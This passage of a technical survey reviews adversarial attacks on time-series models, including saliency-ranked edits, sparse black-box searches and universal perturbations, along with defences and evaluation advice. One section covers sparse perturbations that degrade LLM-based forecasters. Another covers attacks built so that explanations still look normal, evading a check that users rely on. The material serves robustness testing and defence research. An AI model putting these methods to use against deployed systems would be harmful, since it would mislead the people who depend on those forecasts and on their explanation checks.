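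Attention can still help when combined with gradients. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compared scoring methods on hospital records. A method that weights attention maps by their gradients was consistently the most faithful to what drove the predictions and ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

Few published attacks on time series appear to rank steps by attention weights, although Kurniawan and colleagues mention the approach in their survey. Ranking by gradients or masking is better tested.

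### Benchmarks with known answers

Gradient and masking scores can also be unreliable on time series. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail and colleagues (a different group from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues) tested nine scoring methods on four types of network. They used artificial series in which they had placed the informative values themselves, so they knew which entries the methods should find. The methods, which included plain gradients, integrated gradients and two kinds of masking, often failed to find them. A common error was to mix up time and channels, for example by finding the right time step but not the right channel.

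Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two. It masks a whole time step and takes the total change in the scores as that step's importance. It then scores the channels within important steps in the same way and multiplies the two results. This visibly improved most methods, but not SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, which both average gradients over randomly altered inputs. It computes at least one new set of scores per time step, so a 96-step window takes about a hundred times as much computation as a plain gradient. Islam and Fox (2024) developed a windowed version for current forecasting models that better accounts for how past steps depend on each other and aims to be more efficient.

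These benchmarks check whether a score finds the time steps that carry information about the answer. But a model can also react strongly to a step that carries none, and such a step is an excellent target for an attacker. A tester should therefore judge a ranking by how much damage an attack does when it changes the top k steps.

### Editing the important moments of handwriting

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) compares rankings by gradient, masking and attention for an attack that adds and removes time steps. Online handwriting is a series of pen positions, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Adding noise makes the strokes jitter, so the attack leaves most positions unchanged. In each round, it deletes the point with the highest score and inserts a new point halfway between the pair of neighbouring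 points with the lowest average score, which keeps the length constant. It repeats this until the predicted character changes or the rounds run out.

The scores come from Grad-CAM, a method from image research. Grad-CAM multiplies each internal signal of a convolutional network by that signal's average gradient for the original class, then adds up the results at each time step. The highest score marks the time step that most supports the original class.

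The attackers had full access to one small convolutional network and then submitted the altered digits once to three other models. The table shows accuracy after the attack. The last column gives the best result for each model among seven attacks that add noise.

| Model | Clean | Editing | Best noise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network | 98.9% | 25.5% | 0.7% |
| Larger convolutional network | 98.8% | 58.2% | 70.5% |
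| Recurrent network | 98.8% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
| Transformer | 98.2% | 68.8% | 83.3% |

Noise was far more effective against the network it was computed on, but editing transferred better to other networks. Editing's advantage in transfer was larger on Chinese characters, where editing cut a transformer's accuracy to 47.9% and no noise attack got it below 90%.

Tamura and colleagues then replaced Grad-CAM with the Euclidean length of the gradient at each step. The attacked network's accuracy on digits fell to 64.6%, compared with 25.5% under Grad-CAM, and the recurrent network's fell to 88.8%, compared with 70.2%. They conclude that Grad-CAM suits this kind of editing better, but part of the difference may come from the size of the edits. Grad-CAM tended to pick neighbouring points, which distorted the characters more. The average distance from the original image was 14.3 with Grad-CAM and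 9.9 with gradient length, so the comparison doesn't show which ranking lowers accuracy more for the same distortion.

There is also reason to expect gradients to do badly here, because deleting a point moves every reading between the deletion and the insertion by one position, and the gradient at the deleted point covers only a small part of that change. For example, deleting the 17 from the window (14, 13, 17, 16, 15, 18) and inserting 16.5 between the last two readings gives (14, 13, 16, 15, 16.5, 18), which changes steps three, four and five by up to 1.5.

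The same arithmetic applies to the characters that changed class after a single round. Tamura and colleagues take this change as a sign that the correct label depended on one time step, but it may equally have depended on the timing of all the steps in between.

### Importance scores that an attacker can steer

People also use importance scores as explanations, and may check whether a model used a sensible part of the signal before they act on its output. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can force a wrong label while keeping the explanation on the part of the signal the user expects.

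The TSEF attack requires full knowledge of both the classifier and the method that explains it. It first learns a mask over the series. Ordinary masking tests one step at a time, but TSEF searches for a set of steps whose suppression brings both the label and the explanation closer to the attacker's targets. It favours sets with few steps, grouped in connected stretches. It then strengthens or weakens selected frequencies in those stretches. No value may change by more than a tenth of the series' range, a fairly generous limit.

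The researchers compared TSEF with PGD on several datasets. They measured how well the explanation matched the chosen region by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match. The figures below are for the explanation method TimeX++.

| Dataset | Attack | Reached the target label | Match with the chosen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (artificial) | PGD | 84.6% | 0.258 |
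| LowVar (artificial) | TSEF | 84.8% | 0.845 |
| ECG (heartbeats) | PGD | 94.6% | 0.639 |
| ECG (heartbeats) | TSEF | 95.1% | 0.713 |

On LowVar, random noise of the same maximum size left the match at 0.786 and almost never produced the target label. The explanation therefore looked more normal under TSEF than under harmless noise. The difference was much smaller on heartbeats, where an older attack that also targets explanations reached 0.705.

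Wang and colleagues also prove, under technical assumptions, that a single dense step like FGSM's spreads importance outside the chosen region, by an amount that grows with the number of entries outside it. In line with this, choosing where to act mattered more than filtering by frequency. On another artificial dataset, removing the mask cut the success rate from 78.9% to 49.1%, while removing the frequency filter cut it to 67.8%. Small changes may still spill into the steps around the mask, because the formula as written filters the selected stretch over the whole length of the series.

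A shift in the explanation can reveal an ordinary PGD attack, but not one designed to keep the explanation stable. Testers who rank time steps should compute the scores on clean data, because an attacker may have manipulated the scores from an altered series.

### Why the top k steps may not be the best k

All of these rankings except TSEF's mask score steps one at a time, but the attack changes k steps together. This makes no difference for a linear model, but in other models the effect of one change can depend on the others. For example, suppose two models each read three values, all equal to 1, and the attacker can raise any of them by 0.1. The table shows how far each model's output rises.

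| Steps raised | 2 × larger of x₁ and x₂, plus x₃ | 2 × smaller of x₁ and x₂, plus x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 only | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the first model, steps one and two have the highest individual scores, but they duplicate each other, so pairing either one with step three does more damage than pairing them together. This can happen in networks that use max pooling, a common design that keeps only the largest signal over time. In the second model, steps one and two look useless individually but do the most damage as a pair. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes the related argument that a flat list with one score per feature can't faithfully describe a time series model as a whole.

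Resetting the other steps can also make the remaining changes wrong. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two readings, 0.4 and −0.2, the iterative attack raised both by 1 to get the largest product. If a sparse attack keeps only the change to the first reading, the product becomes 1.4 × (−0.2) = −0.28, which is lower than the clean −0.08. With the second reading fixed, the attacker should have lowered the first to −0.6, for a product of 0.12. After choosing the steps, an attacker should therefore recompute the changes with all other steps held at their clean values. As Su and colleagues describe it, the method of Wu and colleagues omits this recomputation.

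A greedy search handles some of these interactions. It changes the best single step, rescores the remaining steps with that change in place, and repeats until it has changed k steps. In the first model it finds the best pair by picking step one or two and then step three. In the second it picks step three first and so misses the best pair. Choosing five of 96 steps this way takes 96 + 95 + 94 + 93 + 92 = 470 trials. Trying every set of five would take about 61 million, which is why some attacks search for the set of steps and the changes jointly.

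## Searching for a sparse perturbation directly

Ranking-based attacks choose the time steps first and the changes afterwards. A direct search chooses both together, by trying to solve

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), where |δₜ| ≤ ε at every step and δₜ ≠ 0 at no more than k steps

The cap on size causes little trouble, because an attacker can clip any change that exceeds it. The cap on the number of steps is what makes the problem hard. A 96-step window contains

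(96 × 95 × 94 × 93 × 92) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 61,124,064

different sets of five steps. At a thousand queries per second, trying each set once would take 17 hours for a single window. If the attacker may change nine steps, just under 10% of the window, there are 1.3 trillion sets and the search would take 41 years. Published attacks therefore settle for a good set instead of the best one, and a better set may exist whenever they fail.

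Gradient methods cannot handle the limit on the number of changed steps directly, because the count jumps by one as soon as a step changes and then stays the same however large that change becomes. *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization* (Liu, Li and Chen, 2024) replaces the count with a smooth penalty, the sum of δₜ² / (δₜ² + σ²) over all steps. With σ = 0.01, an unchanged step counts as 0, a change of 0.01 as 0.5 and a change of 0.1 as 0.99.

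The penalty did not produce very sparse attacks. On the UCR archive, it left about 14 values per series unchanged, or nearly so, when the target was an Inception network. In a 500-step series, that would be 3% of the values. On the other three networks, an ordinary ℓ1 penalty left more values unchanged than the smooth penalty did. The smooth penalty left 221 values unchanged on one network, MACNN, but the success rate fell from 58% without a penalty to 40%. A penalty also doesn't let the tester set k directly, which makes it hard to compare two attacks at the same budget.

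### Narrowing down regions with a tree

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, search for influential steps region by region. Their attack, BlackTreeS, sees only the classifier's outputs and tries to produce a particular wrong label. It works in rounds:

1. Split the series into four regions. Raise every value in one region slightly, query the model and record how far the output moves. Do the same for the other regions.
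2. Keep the K regions with the highest scores, split each into four and score the parts. Continue until the regions are single time steps.
3. Estimate the gradient at those K steps by raising each value separately.
4. Change the K steps accordingly. If the model still does not return the wanted label, begin another round from the altered series.

The attack stops when it succeeds, when no region scores highly enough, or when it has changed more than 100 positions. K is 20 in the main experiments, so it limits the steps added per round, not the total.

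The saving in queries is modest. Series in the UWave dataset have 315 steps and three channels, so estimating the gradient at every entry would take 945 queries, plus one for the starting point. The tree scores 4, then 16, then 64 regions, then splits the best 20 into 80 parts, most of them single steps. With a few more splits and 60 queries for the gradients, a round takes roughly 225 to 265 queries.

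Region scores can miss important steps when opposite effects cancel. In the forecaster with weights (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, −0.3, 0.4, 0.6), the effects of steps four and five largely cancel. Ding and colleagues report identifying the 50 most influential positions with 81% to 88% accuracy using region scores, compared with 75% to 76% using methods that alter all entries at once. How good these results are depends on how accuracy is defined. If it also counts positions correctly left out, random picks would score 73% on a 315-step series.

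Methods that alter all entries at once estimated each gradient from 100 randomly altered inputs. If a linear model depended equally on all 945 entries, the noise in each entry's estimate would be about three times the true value, and the estimate would have the right sign only 63% of the time. Changing a few entries separately avoids this noise. But noise alone can't explain why two of the methods that alter all entries at once fooled a convolutional network on at least 98.9% of series and an LSTM on only 19.3%. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger nonlinearity of recurrent networks.

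The table compares BlackTreeS with AutoZOOM, the strongest of the older black-box attacks tested, on 88 test series from UWave. The detector is an auto-encoder that flags any series it reconstructs poorly.

| Model | AutoZOOM: success | AutoZOOM: detected | BlackTreeS: success | BlackTreeS: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 19.3% | 90.9% | 27.3% | 6.8% |
| Bidirectional recurrent network | 18.2% | 90.9% | 26.1% | 9.1% |
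| Convolutional network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 56.8% | 80.7% | 60.2% | 21.6% |
| Self-attention model | 67.1% | 96.6% | 73.9% | 28.4% |

On the LSTM, the higher success rate means 24 series instead of 17. The detection rate of 6.8% corresponds to six of the 88 attempts, including those that failed, so the detector may have caught as many as a quarter of the 24 successes. The comparison is cleaner on the convolutional network, where both attacks succeeded on every series. There the detector caught all 88 of AutoZOOM's attacks and only five of BlackTreeS's.

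The success rates are less trustworthy than the drop in detection. PGD, with full access to the gradient, fooled the convolutional network only 58% of the time. It could have made any sparse change within the same cap, so it probably searched badly. BlackTreeS may also have had a looser cap than intended. Its published algorithm clips the change in each round, not the accumulated change, so a time step altered in several rounds could exceed the limit of 0.3.

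Ding and colleagues also replaced the tree search with random positions, keeping the number of positions the same. Averaged over the five models, the success rate on UWave fell from 57.5% to 27.5%, and the detection rate rose from 14.3% to 49.8%. The number of changed steps therefore doesn't determine detectability by itself. On Eye, whose series have 200 steps, random positions still succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the search. The cap of 100 positions allows changes to half of such a series, so a search has less room to improve on random positions.

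In a plotted example, the attack on the bidirectional recurrent network changed the beginning and end of the series, while the attacks on the convolutional and self-attention models mostly changed the middle. Changing the latest steps is a sensible default when attacking forecasters but would be a poor one for these classifiers.

Ding and colleagues' explanation for the low detection rates contains an arithmetic error. They found that a perturbation of UWave must have a Euclidean length below 0.08 to evade the auto-encoder. They calculate that concentrating it on a fiftieth of the positions makes the average change there 50 times larger, but for a fixed Euclidean length the factor is √50, or about seven. Concentration helps the attacker only if the chosen positions matter much more than the rest.

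### Evolving a perturbation

*Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting* (Chen, Dost and colleagues, 2023) uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. Its attack, nVITA, represents a perturbation as a list of 3n numbers, giving the time step, channel and size of each of n changes. To make a new candidate, the algorithm adds a scaled difference between two lists to a third, then mixes the result with an existing list. The candidate replaces the existing list if it does more damage or, in a targeted attack, brings the forecast closer to the target. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on models without them, such as random forests.

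Differential evolution treats the time step as a number that it can shift gradually, so if changing step 60 works well, the search is likely to try nearby steps. This helps when neighbouring steps have similar effects, but helps less when the effects alternate in sign or depend on a few isolated readings.

Xiao and colleagues ran nVITA with a population of 15 for up to 60 generations, so changing one value could take about 900 queries, compared with the limit of 200 in *TSFAdv*. For a single change, trying every option can take fewer queries. A 96-step window with three channels has 288 entries, so testing a full-size rise and a full-size fall at each takes 576 queries and is certain to find the best of them. Evolutionary search makes more sense for larger n, since the same window has 16 billion possible sets of five entries.

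Xiao and colleagues tried to avoid most of these queries by training a small convolutional network to imitate nVITA with n = 1. The network learns from 100 windows that nVITA has already attacked. One output scores how likely nVITA is to change each time step, and the other predicts the size of the change. To attack a new window, the network changes the step with the highest score, without querying the target model.

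The table shows the forecasting error when each value may change by up to 20% of the data's average range. Error is measured as root relative squared error, which is 1 when the forecast is always the mean.

| Dataset and model | Clean | Imitation | nVITA, one value | FGSM, every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, convolutional | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.917 | 1.298 |
| Electricity, GRU | 0.541 | 0.620 | 0.883 | 1.134 |
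| Electricity, LSTM | 0.557 | 0.659 | 0.790 | 0.986 |
| Temperature, convolutional | 0.335 | 0.382 | 0.488 | 1.071 |
| Temperature, GRU | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.419 | 1.015 |
| Temperature, LSTM | 0.322 | 0.390 | 0.469 | 1.254 |

On electricity data, changing one value per window caused about half as much damage as changing every value. On temperature data, it caused 14% to 21% as much. The difference suggests that the electricity forecasters depended much more heavily on single readings.

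Xiao and colleagues describe the imitation as comparable to nVITA, but in these six cases it increased the error by only 19% to 46% of the amount nVITA did. It came closer when they multiplied its changes by 1.75, which can push them past the limit imposed on nVITA. On exchange rates and oil prices, the imitation chose the same time step as nVITA in at most 20% of windows, though nVITA itself increased the error only slightly there.

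The imitation takes less than a second per window, while nVITA averaged 3.5 seconds on electricity data and up to 16 on oil prices. But the attacker must first run nVITA on 100 windows, which takes about 90,000 queries at these settings. The imitation saves queries only if the attacker plans to attack many more windows, and the preparation may attract attention.

### Subspace pursuit against language-model forecasters

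A greedy search keeps every time step it picks, even if later picks make an early one unnecessary. *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Fuqiang Liu and Sicong Jiang, instead adapts subspace pursuit, a signal-processing method that can drop earlier choices.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the next three temperatures, and an attacker wants to raise the first two by one degree each without affecting the third. The attacker may change two of three readings. Raising each by one degree has these effects:

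| Reading | First forecast | Second forecast | Third forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +1 | 0 |

A greedy search picks A first because A alone comes closest to the target. Adding B next reduces the error as much as adding C. The best combination of A and B raises A by 1 and B by 0.2, which moves the forecasts by 1, 0.8 and 0.4 and leaves a squared error of 0.2.

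Subspace pursuit also starts with A and B. It then adds C, which would reduce the remaining error, and calculates the best changes to all three readings together. The best changes leave A as it was and raise B and C by one degree each, so the method drops A and meets the target exactly with the other two. In general, it holds k readings, adds up to k promising ones, recalculates all the changes and keeps the k readings with the largest changes. It repeats this until the result stops improving.

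This example is linear, and its effects are known exactly. A black-box attacker has to estimate the effects from queries, and these effects vary with the input. Language models usually also sample their output at random, so the same history can produce different forecasts. The attacker then has to separate the effect of a small change from this random variation, usually by repeating queries.

Liu and Jiang report that changing 10% of the input substantially worsened the forecasts of LLMTime, TimeGPT and Time-LLM. LLMTime writes the series out as text for a general language model, and the models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral. TimeGPT is a large model pretrained on time series, and Time-LLM adapts a language model to forecasting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models.

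The dense attack by Liu, Jiang and colleagues had already succeeded against the same three systems. It changes all 96 readings of the input, with a perturbation scale of 2%, whereas a sparse attack limited to 10% of the readings could change only nine. Neither attack needs the model's gradients, so they differ mainly in the access to the data they assume. The dense attack suits someone who can rewrite the whole history, while a few brief intrusions could be enough to alter nine readings.

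The sparse attack succeeds without changing every reading, but this doesn't show how much weaker it is than an attack that changes them all. Measuring the difference requires running both attacks on the same windows with the same cap per reading, because the sparse attack could otherwise make up for fewer changes with larger ones. The comparison should also include an attack that changes only the latest nine readings, because this simple rule might do nearly as well as subspace pursuit.

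### Attacking a forecast through other series

An attacker who wants to mislead the forecast for one company's shares could trade in other companies' shares and leave the target's price history untouched. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Linbo Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of attack on a model that forecasts ten related series together.

Linbo Liu and colleagues use a limit, κ, on the number of series an attack can change, not the number of time steps. With ten series of 96 steps, κ = 1 allows changes to one series at all 96 steps. A limit of k = 5 time steps allows changes at only five steps, but to as many as 50 values if the attacker can reach all ten series. The limit on series fits an attacker who controls one sensor indefinitely, while the limit on steps fits one who has brief access to all of them. Liu and colleagues describe their randomised attack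 as selecting both series and time steps, but their formulas contain only one yes-or-no choice per series.

They begin with a deterministic attack that runs projected gradient descent on all the series, adds up the absolute changes to each, and keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals, excluding the target. Like the method of Wu and colleagues, it removes the other changes without recomputing the ones it keeps. The totals may also be a poor measure of importance, because if most changes reach the size limit, every series has nearly the same total.

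The randomised attack makes the selection part of the optimisation. A component called a sparse layer gives each series i its own probability of being attacked:

rᵢ = κ · √(γᵢ / (d · (γ₁ + … + γ_d)))

Here d is the number of series, and the optimiser adjusts the positive numbers γ. For each attack, the layer randomly selects which series to change and draws their perturbations from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the optimiser also adjusts. The formula keeps the expected number of changed series at or below κ.

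A single draw can exceed that number. If κ is 3 and each of the nine series other than the target has a 30% chance of being changed, more than three change in 27% of draws. The formula also prevents the layer from concentrating its probability on one series. With ten series and κ = 1, no series can have a probability above 32%, and more than a third of draws change nothing. The randomised attack therefore has a different budget from the deterministic one, even at the same κ.

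Both attacks worsened forecasts of a single target series in electricity data. Forecasts were scored by weighted quantile loss, which evaluates a predicted range of values and is lower for better forecasts. Changing one other series raised the loss by 20% with the deterministic attack and 50% with the randomised one. With κ = 5, the increases were 102% and 214%. On road traffic data, however, the deterministic attack slightly improved the forecasts at κ = 1 and κ = 3, reducing the loss from 0.228 to 0.219 and 0.215.

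The attacker also needs a model of how the series affect one another. Linbo Liu and colleagues computed a perturbation of series 5 on a model that forecasts each series alone, and it raised the loss for series 1 from 0.288 to 0.322. When they computed the perturbation on the joint model instead, the loss rose to 0.390, about three times the increase.

### Smoothing and adversarial training

Linbo Liu and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest trains the forecaster on noisy data. Randomised smoothing also averages the model's forecasts over many noisy copies of the input when it is in use. The third, which they call a mini-max defence, is a form of adversarial training that alternates between adjusting a sparse layer to cause as much error as possible and adjusting the forecaster to predict well despite it. The defender does not know the attacker's κ or target series.

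The table shows the loss on electricity data under the randomised attack.

| κ | No defence | Noisy training | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.827 | 1.010 | 0.616 |
| 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

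Adversarial training helped most when the attacker could change many series. On traffic data with κ = 9, it reduced the loss under the randomised attack from 0.408 to 0.191. Results were mixed at κ = 1, which represents an attacker who controls a single sensor. All three defended models did worse than the undefended one under the randomised attack on electricity data. They did better under the deterministic attack on electricity data and under both attacks on traffic data, but they were ahead by a similar or larger margin without any attack.

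Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee, though a weak one. For any threshold, the perturbation can change the probability that the forecast falls below it by at most

(√d / σ) · ‖δ‖₂

where σ is the noise level. A probability can never change by more than 1, so the guarantee is informative only when this bound is below 1. With ten series, that requires a perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than 0.32σ, which is smaller than the typical noise added to a single reading. An attack that changes a whole series noticeably will usually fall outside it. The guarantee also assumes noise of the same size everywhere, whereas the experiments scaled the noise with each reading.

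### Choosing k

A test at a single k gives one point on a curve, so an evaluator should try several values and plot the error against k. For the six-weight forecaster with a limit of 0.1 per step, the largest possible shifts are:

| Steps changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in forecast | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.165 |

The first step adds 0.06 and the sixth only 0.005. Three steps achieve 79% of the full effect, so k = 3 or 4 captures most of this model's weakness. If all six weights were equal, the curve would be a straight line and give no reason to prefer any particular k. The evaluator would then have to base k on how many readings an attacker could plausibly change. That number should be marked on the plot whatever the curve's shape.

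A plateau can also come from the attack. In the electricity experiment of Linbo Liu and colleagues, where κ takes the place of k, the randomised attack added about 0.145 to the loss for each of the first three series, but only 0.016 per series between seven and nine. The deterministic attack kept adding between 0.046 and 0.080 per series up to nine. Both attacks used the same model and data, so one flat curve doesn't prove that the remaining series are harmless. An evaluator can check a plateau in k by running a strong point-wise attack on the whole window. If this attack does much more damage, either the remaining steps still matter or the sparse search has stalled.

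The curve should never fall, because any perturbation allowed at k is also allowed at k + 1. A dip like the one on the traffic data means the attack missed a better perturbation. Starting each search from the best perturbation found at the previous k, and keeping it if the search finds nothing better, prevents such dips.

Classifiers need a different plot because their labels change only when the output crosses a threshold. If the six-weight model switched labels after a shift of 0.12, attacks on one or two steps would always fail and the best attack on three would always succeed. A curve that is flat at small k can therefore still rise at larger k. The evaluator should record the smallest k that changes each series' label and plot the share of series whose label can be changed with k or fewer steps. Adding curves for randomly chosen steps and for the latest steps shows how much the search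 contributes.

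## Using one perturbation on many inputs

In a universal attack, the attacker computes a single perturbation in advance from a set of example inputs. Applying it then requires no gradients, queries or search, and the attacker does not need to observe a live signal to perturb it.

### Two objectives and three success rates

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attacked classifiers that read EEG, the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp. Earlier attacks on these classifiers needed the complete recording, and by then it was too late to alter it. The researchers instead looked for a single δ that changes the label of a chosen share of N example recordings:

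(number of inputs with f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ f(xᵢ)) / N ≥ target share, where |δₜ| ≤ ε

This share changes only in jumps, so the alternative is to maximise the average loss:

(L(f(x₁ + δ), y₁) + … + L(f(x_N + δ), y_N)) / N

Either way, the perturbation has to be tested on inputs outside the N examples. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) includes unseen test inputs in its definition.

Papers also define success rate differently. Suppose a perturbation cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 40% and corrects none of the model's mistakes. Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, would report a success rate of 60%, because they count every wrong label after the attack. By this definition, a perturbation that does nothing would have a success rate of 20% on this model. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*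 would report 50%, because it counts errors only among inputs that the model labeled correctly before the attack. The share of labels that changed would be at least 40%.

### Building the perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues devised the basic algorithm for images:

1. Start with δ at zero and add it to the first example.
2. If the label has already changed, move to the next example.
3. If not, find the smallest extra change that would change the label, and add it to δ.
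4. Clip δ to the limit and move to the next example.
5. Go through the examples repeatedly until δ fools the target share or the passes run out.

For example, two inputs of three steps each might have gradients of (1, −1, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.5) for the score that the attacker wants to raise, and each label might change once that score rises by 0.09. The smallest change that changes the first input's label is (0.04, −0.04, 0.02). It raises the second input's score by only 0.01, so the algorithm adds about (0.036, 0.036, 0.018). The total, about (0.076, −0.004, 0.038), is enough to change both labels. The two changes nearly cancel at the middle step and add up at the other two.

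Rathore and colleagues adapted this algorithm to time series. In step three they search along the gradient of the loss and skip any example on which the single-step FGSM attack cannot fool the model. Liu and colleagues instead run gradient descent on the average loss, much as one trains a network. After each pass they test δ on validation data and keep the best version.

On images, direct optimisation is usually stronger than the original algorithm. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists results for five image classifiers. The original algorithm changed 78% to 93% of labels, and one direct method changed 89% to 96%. The time series results of Rathore and colleagues may therefore understate what a universal attack can do.

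### The price of reuse

With a limit of 0.1 per step, separate perturbations can raise each of the two scores by 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.25. A shared perturbation can raise the average by only 0.15, because the two inputs need opposite changes at the middle step. In general, the best average gains, as long as the gradients stay roughly constant, are

separate: ε × average over inputs of (|g₁| + … + |g_T|)

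shared: ε × (|average g₁| + … + |average g_T|)

where gₜ is an input's gradient at step t. The difference is the price of reuse. It is zero for a linear forecaster that the attacker wants to push in one direction, because every input has the same gradient.

A perturbation shared across inputs can increase a forecaster's squared error less than separate perturbations for each input. Suppose half the forecasts are 0.5 too high, half are 0.5 too low, and the attacker can shift any forecast by 0.165. Separate perturbations move each forecast away from the truth and add 0.192 to the average squared error. A shared perturbation moves all the forecasts in the same direction, which makes half of them worse and half better, and adds only 0.027.

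If the gradients had nothing in common, a universal attack might still appear to work on the examples used to fit it. With 100 examples whose gradients have equal size and random signs, the best shared perturbation would achieve about 8% of the gain from perturbing each example separately. This gain would come from fitting chance patterns in those examples, and the expected gain on new inputs would be zero.

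The best perturbation can also differ between the two objectives. In the example with two inputs, the average gain is 0.15 whether the attacker leaves the middle step alone or raises it by 0.1. Leaving it alone increases both scores by 0.15, while raising it increases one score by 0.05 and the other by 0.25. If a score increase of 0.12 changes the label, leaving the step alone fools both inputs and raising it fools one. If the label changes only after an increase of 0.2, leaving the step alone fools neither input and raising it still fools one.

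Universal attacks work on real networks because the gradients for different inputs share directions. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives two explanations, both from work on images rather than time series. One is that the directions that change the label most directly lie in a small part of the input space. The other is that the perturbation carries features of its own, which the network recognises so strongly that the original image acts like background noise.

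### Results on unseen series

Rathore and colleagues tested universal perturbations on ResNet classifiers for 54 UCR datasets, with a limit of 0.1 per step. They computed each perturbation from training series and measured accuracy on test series. The table compares the results with those of FGSM and BIM.

| Dataset | Clean | Universal | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 97.7% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 3.4% |
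| ECG5000 | 93.5% | 87.5% | 73.2% | 32.0% |
| RefrigerationDevices | 51.7% | 53.9% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Trace | 100% | 34.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Average of all 54 | 80% | 43% | 31% | 16% |

On average, the universal perturbation caused 58% of the accuracy loss that BIM did, but the difference between the two attacks varied widely across datasets. It was small on Fish, where under 10% of the training series were enough to reach a 70% success rate. On RefrigerationDevices, individual attacks almost always succeeded, while the universal perturbation slightly improved accuracy.

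On the Trace dataset, BIM did less damage than the universal perturbation, even though it could have used that same perturbation, so it searched badly. The universal attack also beat FGSM on ten datasets. A universal perturbation is therefore an easy check on an individual attack. If the universal perturbation does more damage within the same limit, the individual attack needs fixing.

Accuracy did not fall on nine datasets, and on seven of those it matched the accuracy on clean data to a tenth of a percentage point. The perturbation may have been close to zero on these datasets, because the algorithm skips training series on which FGSM cannot fool the classifier and so may have had few series to build it from. The lack of a drop is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

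Some universal perturbations cannot reduce accuracy below a certain level. On the Meat and SmallKitchenAppliances datasets, accuracy fell to exactly 33.3%. This would happen if the perturbation pushed every series into the same one of three equally common classes, since the third that belonged there would still be labelled correctly.

In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, Kroll (2025) built a universal attack that needs only the model's labels. It uses differential evolution, the search method behind nVITA, to find a smoothed perturbation that changes as many labels as possible in a small set of series kept apart from the model's training and test data. Kroll applied it to three models that learn features from unlabelled series and pass them to a separate classifier. The table shows the share of clean accuracy lost, averaged over 128 UCR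 datasets, with the perturbation limited to 0.1.

| Model | Universal, labels only | PGD, separate for each series |
|---|---|---|
| Series2Vec | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| TS-TCC | 10.6% | 20.1% |
| TS2Vec | 6.9% | 7.3% |

Kroll concludes that TS2Vec is the most robust model and attributes this to its training on masked and cropped versions of each series. But PGD, which has access to gradients, clearly beat the fixed pattern only on TS-TCC, so PGD's figures for the other two models may be too low. The fixed pattern's figures may also be too low, because the search for it used only 15% of each training set, or about two of the 16 series in DiatomSizeReduction. Kroll also ran each attack only once per dataset.

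Su and colleagues (2026) and Fink and colleagues (2026) each fitted a shared perturbation to overlapping windows of a record and measured its effect on those same windows. Their results therefore do not show whether the perturbation would work on a new record.

### One transformation for each class

An attacker can reduce the price of reuse by sharing a rule instead of fixed numbers. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, call their version TSA-STAT. It replaces each reading x with

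x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

and learns separate values of a₀, a₁ and a₂ for every time step and channel. An ordinary universal perturbation is the special case where a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.

In the example with two inputs, suppose the middle reading is −1 in the first input and 1 in the second. Multiplying it by 1.1 lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, and both changes increase the score. If the perturbation also adds 0.1 to the other two readings, both scores rise by the full 0.25, as much as they would with a separate perturbation for each input.

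Belkhouja and Doppa present a theorem that polynomials can produce altered series that added perturbations cannot. This is an advantage only when the attacker applies the same polynomial or perturbation to several inputs. For a single input, subtracting the original series from the altered one gives an added perturbation with the same effect. In their tests of universal attacks, polynomials of degree one and two worked better than a fixed perturbation, and higher degrees added little.

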